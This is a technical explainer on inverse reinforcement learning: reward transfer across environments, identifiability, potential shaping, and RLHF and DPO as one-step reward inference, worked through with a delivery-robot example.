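# Transferable Reward Functions from Inverse Reinforcement Learning

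## What would it mean for a learned reward to transfer?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. It expresses those goals as a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this rule by hand, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL instead takes recordings of an expert, usually a person, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. An engineer can then use that function to train a new agent. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early case in which researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the learned reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

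Much of the interest in IRL comes from the hope that a learned reward can be reused. If the reward captures what the expert was trying to achieve, it should still produce good behaviour when the road, the robot or the weather differs from that in the recordings.

### States, actions and returns

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities. The reward may depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the next state as well.

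A delivery robot stands at the door of a building and needs to reach its charging dock. It can take a two-move route past the top of a staircase or a four-move route through a corridor. It cannot turn back, so it chooses only once, at the door. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 10, falling down the stairs gives −50, and either event ends the episode. All other moves give 0.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either with certainty or with set probabilities. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first move counts in full, one on the second is multiplied by 0.9, and one on the fourth by 0.9³ = 0.729. The short route therefore returns 9 and the long route 7.29. Some models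 instead use a horizon, a fixed number of steps after which the episode stops. In discounted problems, 1/(1 − γ), here ten moves, plays a similar role.

On a dry floor the dynamics are deterministic, meaning each action has only one possible outcome. Now suppose the floor is wet, and a robot on the short route slips and falls on its first move with probability 0.1. The dynamics are now stochastic, and the short route's return is 9 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. The value of a policy is its average return, which for the short route is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1. The corridor still yields 7.29, so the optimal policy (the one with the highest value) switches to the corridor, even though the reward hasn't changed.

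### Why infer a reward when one could copy the policy?

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of finding the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, addressed the problem for MDPs. They assumed that the expert behaves optimally and derived three algorithms, two for a learner that knows the expert's whole policy and one for a learner that has only a finite set of trajectories. They called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that Jordan Alexander (2018) quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a copied policy useless, while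 the reward remains as valid as before. Arora and Doshi trace this reasoning to Russell.

Behavioural cloning, the older and simpler approach, skips the reward and fits a policy directly to the demonstrations. Suppose an expert steers the robot on the dry floor and always takes the stairs. The cloned policy amounts to "at the door, take the short route", and on a wet floor it earns 3.1 on average when 7.29 was possible. An agent that has the expert's true reward and knows the floor is wet can compute a new policy, which takes the corridor.

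But many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a learned reward is better than cloning only if it also gives the right answer elsewhere. Nobody falls on a dry floor, so the demonstrations contain no information about how bad a fall is. A learned reward of 10 at the dock with no penalty for a fall therefore explains the expert perfectly. On the wet floor, the same reward values the short route at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, above the corridor's 7.29, so the robot goes past the stairs and has exactly the same loss as the cloned policy.

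### An expert who sometimes errs

Real experts are not perfectly consistent, and much of the recent theory allows for that with an entropy-regularised expert. Such an expert maximises the expected return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus at each step is τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, where entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the actions and the temperature τ sets how much the spread counts. The best policy under this objective follows a softmax rule:

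π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing to act in the same noisy way, and the sum runs over all available actions b. On the dry floor the two Q-values are 9 and 7.29. With τ = 1, the expert takes the short route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.71)), about 0.85. With τ = 5 the probability drops to 0.58, and with τ = 0.1 the expert practically never takes the corridor.

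The noise lets the learner infer how much better one route is than the other, whereas an expert who never errs shows only which is better. If the expert picks the short route 85% of the time, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities equals the difference in Q divided by τ. But the learner has to assume that this model describes the expert. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider it alongside two alternatives. One is the exactly optimal expert of Ng and Russell. The other applies the softmax to ordinary optimal values, which describes someone who may err now but weighs each action as if no further errors would follow. The two softmax models coincide for a robot with a single choice but generally differ in longer tasks, and the learner must commit to one of the three models before it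 can infer anything.

### Measuring the loss

Arora and Doshi compare ways to score a learned reward and settle on the difference in value between the optimal policies for the learned and true rewards. Both values are calculated with the true reward. Subtracting the learned reward from the true one is misleading because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the optimal policy, while two rewards that differ for only a few state-action pairs can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the two policies disagree is also misleading, since one wrong action at a crucial point may ruin the task.

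Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a definition of transfer. Write V(π; r, P) for the value of policy π under reward r and dynamics P. Let r be the expert's true reward, r̂ the learned one, and π̂ the policy that is optimal for r̂ under P. The suboptimality of the learned reward under P is

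SubOpt(r̂, P) = max over π of V(π; r, P) − V(π̂; r, P)

and r̂ is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if SubOpt(r̂, P) ≤ ε for every P in the set. So the agent plans with the learned reward, and the true reward decides how well it did. The reward that ignores falls has suboptimality 0 on the dry floor and 7.29 − 3.1 = 4.19 on the wet one, which makes it ε-transferable to the pair only if ε is at least 4.19. One ε has to cover the whole set. Exact transfer means ε = 0, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call that unrealistic for a learner with finite data. The definition also takes for granted that the new agent finds the best policy for r̂, so the loss it measures comes from the reward and not from poor planning.

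In their theorems, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour include the entropy bonus in V, and π̂ is the softmax policy for r̂. With temperature τ = 1, the softmax policy for the reward that ignores falls takes the robot past the wet stairs only 69% of the time, and its suboptimality with the bonus included is 2.30 instead of 4.19. The bonus is at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions at each step, so the two suboptimality values get closer as the temperature falls. At higher temperatures, a small ε does not by itself guarantee an equally small loss of return without the bonus.

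The choice of the set matters as much as the size of ε. If the set contains only the environment in which the expert acted, a learner can pass without knowing the reward at all, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to the next car. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its average feature totals. A policy that matches the expert's totals has the same value as the expert's policy whatever the weights are, so the learner doesn't need to find them. If the dynamics change, the expert's totals are no longer the right target.

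Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured performance outside the training environments. They use the same notion of suboptimality with a finite horizon and report its largest value over a set of dynamics. This worst-case loss is the smallest ε for which the reward transfers to that set. In one experiment they generated random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 expert trajectories, and tested it on 1,000 unseen dynamics. When the ten training dynamics differed to a similar degree, the worst-case loss was 0.15 for behavioural cloning in a single environment, 0.18 for a reward learned in a single environment, and 0.03 for a reward learned from trajectories spread over environments that the algorithm selected. With a more uneven training set, the losses were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.13, in the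 same order.

Learning a reward gave an advantage over copying the policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments rather than one. This raises doubts about the original case for IRL, although the problems were small and artificial, and scoring used the true reward, which is never available in practice.

### What can change between one task and the next

"A new environment" can mean at least four things, and a method that copes with one of them may fail on another.

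The starting state may change. Demonstrations constrain a reward mainly through the states the expert reached. If the robot starts at the foot of the stairs, where no demonstration has passed, a cloned policy has nothing to copy, and a learned reward helps only if it scores that part of the building correctly. Villin and colleagues count the distribution of starting states as part of the dynamics, so their definition covers this case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour keep that distribution fixed and vary only the transition probabilities.

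Most of the theory concerns changes in the transition probabilities, such as those caused by a wet floor, new walls, a heavier load or a different vehicle.

The discount factor may change too. Suppose there is a weak charger worth 6 one move from the robot's door. With γ = 0.9 the dock is worth 9, so the robot passes the charger. With γ = 0.5 the dock is worth only 5, so the robot stops at the charger, although the building and the reward are the same. Lazzati and Metelli allow the start, the dynamics and the discount factor to differ all at once. They also allow a limit on some cost, which for the robot might be battery use. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) lets the dynamics, the discount factor and the strength of the entropy term vary. Its motivating example is a car that learns from drivers on a closed test track and then has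 to drive on city streets.

Finally, the goal may change, for example from reaching the dock to taking a parcel to the kitchen. The definitions above don't cover this case because they all use the expert's old reward to evaluate the new behaviour. Transferring the reward to a new goal requires specifying which parts of it still apply, such as the penalty for falling, and which do not.

### Acting where nobody has demonstrated

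Transfer matters particularly to researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A reward inferred from people would guide a system in situations where no person has shown what to do, and perhaps where no person could. A natural check is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, a paper on comparing rewards directly, points out that such a test covers only the evaluation environment, and that the same reward may favour very different behaviour in a slightly different one.

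*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that reward functions based on human input often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it, and gives a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to very poor results under the true reward. Something similar can happen to the robot. Suppose the learner sees that every run gets past the stairs safely and gives 5 points for doing so, while getting the penalty for a fall exactly right. The robot still behaves as the expert did on the dry floor, but on the wet floor the short route past the stairs scores 0.9 × (5 + 9) − 5 = 7.6 under the learned reward. This is slightly more than the corridor scores, so the robot takes the short route.

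## Why does behaviour in one environment leave the reward undetermined?

Even unlimited demonstrations in a single environment do not determine the expert's reward. From these, a learner can work out the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly by counting how often each action follows each state and where each action leads, but infinitely many rewards still fit what it has seen. Ng and Russell treated this as a key difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question further back, to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing an optimal controller.

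### Rewards that fit trivially

A reward of zero everywhere gives every policy the same value, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Any other constant does the same if the process never ends. A slightly more informative reward gives 1 point when the agent does what the expert did and 0 otherwise. It also fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it is just behavioural cloning written as a reward.

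A learner can rule out the zero reward by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action the expert never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues make this assumption in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), but concede that it may be demanding. For example, a person with two equally good routes to work may well use the same one every day.

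A learner also can't infer the reward's scale from an optimal expert, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policy. It can infer the scale from an entropy-regularised expert if it knows the temperature τ. On the dry floor with τ = 1, the robot's expert takes the stairs 85% of the time; if all rewards were twice as large, it would do so 97% of the time. But doubling the temperature as well brings this back to 85%, so a learner that doesn't know τ can only find the ratio of reward to temperature.

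Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent receives it forever. The robot's episodes end at the dock, which is two moves away by the short route and four by the corridor. An extra 2 points per move raises the return from 9 to 12.8 for the short route and from 7.29 to 14.17 for the corridor, so the robot switches to the corridor to collect more of the bonus.

### Potential shaping

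The most important source of ambiguity first came up as a solution to a different problem. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, but these can lead to unintended behaviour. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a bonus whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

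Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that cannot cause this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode. Then add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Without discounting, these gains and losses sum to zero over any path that returns to its starting state.

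The robot's short route is a chain of three states: the door, the top of the stairs and the dock. The true rewards are 0 for the first move and 10 for the second, and γ = 0.9. If the potentials are 4 at the door, 20 at the top of the stairs and 0 at the dock, the first reward changes by 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 and the second by 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20, so the new rewards are 14 and −10. Reaching the dock is now penalised, but the return from the door is 14 + 0.9 × (−10) = 5, which is the original return of 9 minus the door's potential of 4.

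The potential of the middle state has dropped out, because the first move adds 0.9 × 20 and the second, after discounting, takes it away again. The same happens on a trajectory of any length n:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), summing from t = 0 to n − 1

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero if the episode has ended and shrinks towards zero if the episode goes on forever. Every trajectory from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). The corridor's return also falls by 4, to 3.29, so the short route's return is still 1.71 higher.

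Since the shift is the same on every trajectory, it is the same on average, so the value of every policy from state s falls by Φ(s). Optimal policies therefore stay optimal, and as Klassen points out, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor, as long as the bonus depends on where the agent ends up. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the MDP, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling can make the optimal policy worse in some environment.

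A learner can't distinguish a reward from its shaped version even when the expert is noisy and chooses actions by a softmax over Q-values. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state, and the softmax depends only on differences between Q-values, so the action probabilities don't change. Skalse and colleagues prove that this also holds when the expert's values include the entropy bonus.

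Setting the potential Φ(s) to the optimal value of state s is especially awkward for IRL. This value is 9 at the door, 10 at the top of the stairs and 8.1 at the first point in the corridor. The shaped reward is then 0 for every move on the dry floor except the one from the door into the corridor, which has a reward of 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. This is convenient for reinforcement learning, because an agent that looks only one move ahead behaves optimally. But it removes the reward for reaching the dock, so the shaped reward encodes the optimal plan for this one building without showing the goal behind it.

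### Every reward that fits a noisy expert

Potential shaping produces many rewards that fit, but there could be others. Cao and colleagues settled this for the entropy-regularised expert. They take rewards that depend on the state and the action, and assume that the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature. Every feasible reward then has the form

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

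where π is the expert's policy, the average E is over the next state s′, and v is any function of the state whatsoever. (Many papers write 1/η for the temperature τ.)

The proof is short. The value of a state for this expert is V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ), which turns the softmax rule into π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). Taking logarithms and writing Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows gives

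τ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Solving for r gives the formula with v = V, so every reward that fits has this form.

Conversely, if we choose any v and define r by the formula, then r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] equals τ log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this for Q in the definition of V gives v(s), because the action probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the expert's value function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* uses Jensen's inequality to prove that this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1. Hence v is the value function for r, and the softmax rule gives back π.

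The table shows the formula applied to the dry floor with τ = 1, where the expert takes the stairs with probability 0.847. The dock has v = 0 because the episode ends there.

| | v = the expert's true values | v = 0 everywhere | v = −10 at the top of the stairs, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door to top of stairs | 0 | −0.17 | 8.83 |
| Top of stairs to dock | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Door to corridor | 0 | −1.88 | −1.88 |
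| End of corridor to dock | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of the short route | 9 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Return of the corridor | 7.29 | −1.88 | −1.88 |

The returns differ by 1.71 in every column, and the learner can infer only this difference from the expert's choices at the door. Only the first column contains the true reward. To identify it, the learner would already have to know the expert's values, and the policy contains no information about them.

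Counting parameters also shows that the policy leaves the reward undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n numbers remain free, one for each state. In a problem with 20 states and 5 actions, the reward has 100 entries, and knowing the policy exactly fixes 80 combinations of them and leaves 20 free. If the horizon is finite and the reward may change over time, one number is free for each state at each time step before the end.

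For a noisy expert in a fixed environment, any two feasible rewards on states and actions differ by w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] for some function w. This difference is potential shaping with Φ = −w, averaged over the next state, so shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in the reward. In a one-step problem, the next-state term disappears and the rewards differ by an arbitrary constant for each state.

Cao and colleagues credit the economists Magnac and Thesmar with reaching a similar conclusion earlier, in 2002, for a different model of random choice. The reward is undetermined because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy reflects only the sum of the two.

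An algorithm that returns a single reward must therefore choose v, explicitly or implicitly. Setting v = 0 attributes everything to immediate reward, as if the expert never looked ahead. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods based on maximum entropy, a widely used family of IRL algorithms, implicitly make this assumption. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose explicitly. They extend the formula to general state spaces and select one reward by least squares, giving more weight to the states and actions the expert visits most. This gives the estimation problem a single answer, and they derive error bounds for finite data. They note that their criterion picks a representative of the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity. More data brings the estimate closer to that representative,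 which need not be the reward the expert was pursuing.

### Shifting reward between outcomes

So far the learned reward has depended on the state and the action. If it may also depend on the next state, a second kind of ambiguity appears, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if they have the same average over next states for every state and action:

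E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)]

On the wet floor, the first move of the short route ends in a fall with probability 0.1. The true reward for that move is −50 after a fall and 0 otherwise, which averages −5. A reward of −5 in both cases has the same average. So does a reward of −10 for reaching the top of the stairs safely and +40 for falling down them, since 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 40 = −5. The short route is worth −5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.1 under all three rewards, so the expert, whether optimal or noisy, would behave the same way under each. We could not tell from any number of demonstrations which of the three was the true reward.

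If an outcome has probability zero, its reward doesn't affect the average and can be anything. Falling has probability zero on the dry floor, so a learned reward with no penalty for falling fitted the expert's behaviour there.

S′-redistribution disappears if the learner allows only rewards that depend on the state and action, as Cao and colleagues do. They lose nothing in a fixed environment, because they can replace a reward that depends on the next state with its average over next states. But the average of −5 already includes the 10% chance of slipping. Skalse and colleagues note that this restriction amounts to assuming that the true reward ignores the next state, which may not be true.

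### How the data affect the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly the same. They assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the reward produces the data. One source is less ambiguous than another if it allows strictly fewer such changes. In the table below, a transition is "unreachable" if no run from a possible starting state can include it.

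| Data from one environment | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Policy of a noisy (softmax) expert | Any potential shaping; S′-redistribution |
| Trajectories of a noisy expert | The same, plus rewards of unreachable transitions |
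| Policy of an optimal expert who uses all optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Trajectories of that optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states it visits |

The learner can infer much less from an optimal policy than from a noisy one. With an optimal policy, it can pick almost any new value function ψ, provided it chooses a reward for which E[R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] equals ψ(s) for the optimal actions and is smaller, by any amount, for all the others. Recorded trajectories are even less informative. The optimal expert on the dry floor never enters the corridor, so the rewards inside it can take any values that don't make going there worthwhile.

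Both of the softmax models described earlier leave exactly the same ambiguity, even though they make different assumptions about how the expert plans.

Noise in comparisons is also informative. A person sees two pieces of behaviour and says which is better, choosing each with a probability given by a softmax of their returns with inverse temperature β. If the person compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, and prefers the transition with probability p, then the transition's reward is (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). With β = 1, a preference probability of 88% implies a reward of about 2. Repeating this for every possible transition recovers the entire reward, but it requires people to compare a single transition with nothing happening.

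Comparing whole trajectories is more natural and still provides information that the expert's policy does not. On the wet floor, the policy depends only on the average reward of the first move, whereas comparing a run that ends in a fall with one that reaches the dock gives direct evidence of how bad the fall is. In practice, however, the result relies heavily on unlimited data. The two returns differ by 59, so with β = 1 a person would prefer the fall about twice in 10²⁶ comparisons. Any realistic dataset would show only that falling is much worse.

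If people never make mistakes when comparing runs, their comparisons reveal only how the runs rank, which may not be enough to find the optimal policy. A fall ranks below every run that reaches the dock, whether it is worth −1 or −50. On the wet floor, however, the short route is worth 8.0 if a fall is worth −1 and 3.1 if a fall is worth −50, while the corridor is worth 7.29. The robot should therefore take the short route in the first case and the corridor in the second, but error-free comparisons are the same in both cases.

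### When the ambiguity is harmless

This ambiguity need not matter if the remaining rewards all lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive rescaling. If a noisy expert follows the assumed softmax model, its policy determines the reward up to the first two of these, so any reward that fits the policy also ranks every other policy correctly in that environment. This is useful because training often stops short of the best policy, and a correct ranking means that an improvement under the learned reward is also an improvement under the true one.

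An optimal expert gives a weaker guarantee. The learned reward has the right optimal policies if the expert uses all optimal actions, but except in the simplest problems it may rank other policies wrongly. Suppose the robot can also stay at the door forever, for a return of 0. The reward that gives 1 point for copying the expert and 0 otherwise treats waiting and taking the corridor as equally bad, although the corridor has a return of 7.29. An agent that fails to find the short route then has no reason to go to the dock.

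Even the reward that gives 40 points for falling down the stairs ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does when the chance of slipping is 10%. Skalse and Abate prove this agreement only for the dynamics and discount factor under which the expert acted, and they show that it can fail when either changes.

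## What can a one-step deterministic problem reveal about a reward?

The simplest setting for inferring a reward is one in which the expert acts once, the outcome is certain and the episode ends. The usual way of training chatbots on human preferences also treats the task like this. With no future to consider, Q(s, a) is just the reward r(s, a), and the softmax rule for a noisy expert becomes

π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(r(s, b)/τ)

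Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + c(s)

where c(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(r(s, b)/τ) is the same for every action in the state. When the learner compares two actions in one state, c(s) cancels. If it knows τ, it can therefore work out exactly how much better one action is than the other. But it can't find c(s), which sets the level of the state, because adding the same number to every reward there leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged.

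This free level is another case of potential shaping. The shaping term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here s′ is always terminal, so Φ(s′) = 0 and the term reduces to −Φ(s). In a longer task, shaping that takes 10 points from every action in a state also adds 10γ points to the moves that lead there, and the two changes cancel after discounting. A one-step problem has no moves that lead to the state, so only the subtraction remains.

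### Adding an earlier choice

Suppose the two actions in state A have rewards 1 and 0, and the two actions in state B have rewards 11 and 10. With τ = 1, the expert takes the better action 73% of the time in both states. A learner that sets the worse action's reward to 0 recovers (1, 0) for both. This works as long as the agent cannot influence whether it starts in A or B.

Now the agent first chooses between going to A and going to B. Going to A gives a reward of 2, and going to B gives 0. The agent knows these two rewards, and there is no discounting.

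| | Going to A | Going to B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 11 = 11 |
| Learned reward | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The agent goes to A and loses 8 of a possible 11 points. If the rewards in B were 1,001 and 1,000, it would lose 998, though the one-step behaviour would be the same. So the loss can be arbitrarily large even with unlimited one-step demonstrations.

Watching the expert make the first choice would solve the problem. With τ = 1, the expert would go to A only about once in 3,000 runs, and the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's would be 8. A learner that knew the payments could then infer that being in B is worth 10 more than being in A, although it would need many thousands of runs to estimate the probability of such a rare event. A learner that didn't know the payments would find only the difference between the totals, which is enough for this choice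 but not for another one that leads to the same two states with different payments.

### How large is a preference?

The one-step formula gives the sizes of reward differences only because the expert sometimes errs. In a longer deterministic problem, each plan always leads to the same trajectory, so an expert who never errs reveals at most how the trajectories rank.

Choices between gambles would reveal the missing sizes. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine the return up to a positive scale and an added constant, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Suppose the delivery robot's operator prefers the stairs when the chance of slipping is below 2.9% and the corridor when it is higher. At 2.9% the two routes are worth the same, so 0.971 × 9 + 0.029x = 7.29, and the value x of a fall is about −50. The operator would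 never face this choice if the floor were always dry.

Without gambles, the learner's assumptions about noise determine the sizes of the inferred reward differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes two common models of how people compare two options. Both assume that a person misjudges the value of each option by a random amount. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax rule for two options, assumes that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, while Thurstone's model assumes a normal distribution.

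The choice between the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models can change what an agent should do, even when both are fit to the same data. Suppose people pick the better option 75% of the time in one pair and 99.9% of the time in another. The reward gap in the second pair is 6.3 times as large as in the first under Bradley–Terry, but only 4.6 times as large under Thurstone. An agent that can make either one improvement of the larger size or five of the smaller size should make the large one under Bradley–Terry and the five small ones under Thurstone.

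The amount of noise may also vary from pair to pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who don't pay full attention to what they compare. An even split may then mean that two options are equally good or that people barely looked, and the comparisons can't separate these explanations without further assumptions. A partial check is whether the log odds add up, as Bradley–Terry requires. If X has log odds of 1 over Y, and Y has log odds of 1 over Z, then X must have log odds of 2 over Z. If the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, a set of scores fits them exactly and is unique up to a constant. But comparisons shaped by a habit of favouring concise answers can also pass this check, and the scores then include the habit along with the reward.

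### Longer deterministic problems

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) asked when behaviour determines the reward in deterministic problems with more than one step. They assume an entropy-regularised expert, a known finite horizon and a reward that depends on the state and action but doesn't change over time. With a single starting state, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return (taking τ = 1). The learner can therefore calculate the difference between two trajectories' returns from their probabilities.

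This recovers the return of every trajectory up to one constant, which Kim and colleagues call weak identifiability. In the two-step example, the four trajectories have returns of 3, 2, 11 and 10, and the learner recovers the differences between them. The definition allows a separate constant for each starting state, like c(s) in the one-step problem. The result holds only if the expert can choose the trajectory. In a counterexample from the same paper, every action leads to a random next state, and the expert behaves the same whether or not one state's reward is 10 points higher than the others'.

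Strong identifiability means that the learner can find the reward of every state-action pair, up to one constant for all of them. Without discounting, each trajectory gives a linear equation, because its return is the sum of the rewards along it. The equations have a unique solution if the trajectories differ enough in how often they visit each pair. Kim and colleagues show that this happens if the agent could be at any state-action pair after some number of steps T₀, and the horizon is at least 2T₀. If the agent can get from every pair to every other, such a T₀ exists exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. If one does, the reward is not strongly identifiable at any horizon.

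For example, suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms through several doors and can never stand still, so every cycle has an even length. If we add 5 to the reward of every action in the left room and subtract 5 in the right room, the total reward changes by the same amount for all runs of the same length from the same start, and the expert's behaviour stays the same. If even one action lets the robot stay in the left room for a step, a run that stays there gains more from the change than a run that alternates, and the behaviour differs. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay still. They also provide a fast algorithm for checking the cycle condition.

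This differs from the earlier result, where potential shaping never affects the expert's policy, because runs here stop after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. Shaping therefore leaves a term that depends on the last state, which affects how the expert behaves near the end. A reward that changed over time could cancel this effect, but Kim and colleagues exclude such rewards. *Learning True Objectives*, by Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, also uses linear algebra to characterise several kinds of identifiability for entropy-regularised experts with a finite horizon.

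### Language models as one-step problems

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this process as an MDP without a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added, so the transitions are deterministic and known. Developers usually supply the reward through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the paper treats as a form of IRL. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, typically a Bradley–Terry model, and then train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

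Because annotators judge complete answers, researchers often treat a complete answer as one action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalises this as an MDP with a horizon of one, in which the prompt is the only state and every answer deterministically ends the episode. This is the one-step problem from the start of the section. The probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves that probability unchanged. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

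Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the LLM on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the one-step formula itself. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, the version that Sun and van der Schaar present amounts to

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = τ [log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x)]

where π is the optimal policy and c(x) has cancelled. Practical versions divide each probability by the one from a reference model, to keep the LLM close to its starting point.

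Looking at individual tokens does not reveal more about the reward. A given partial answer can occur at only one step, so there is no T₀ after which the LLM could be at any partial answer, and the sufficient condition of Kim and colleagues fails. The reward also remains ambiguous because if we add 3 points to the token just written and subtract 3 from every token that could come next, the total for every complete answer stays the same.

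The one-step and token-level views are compatible because an answer's reward can be spread over its tokens (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). In *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), Zhong, Shan and colleagues report that common open-source code puts all of the learned reward on the last token. They instead used DPO to derive a reward for each token. Their method beat PPO, the standard training method, by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chatbot answers, and matched PPO with an eighth of the data. In theory, both ways of allocating the reward rank complete answers identically, so the gain probably comes from easier training rather than a better account of what people want.

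### Are one-step rewards enough for one-step use?

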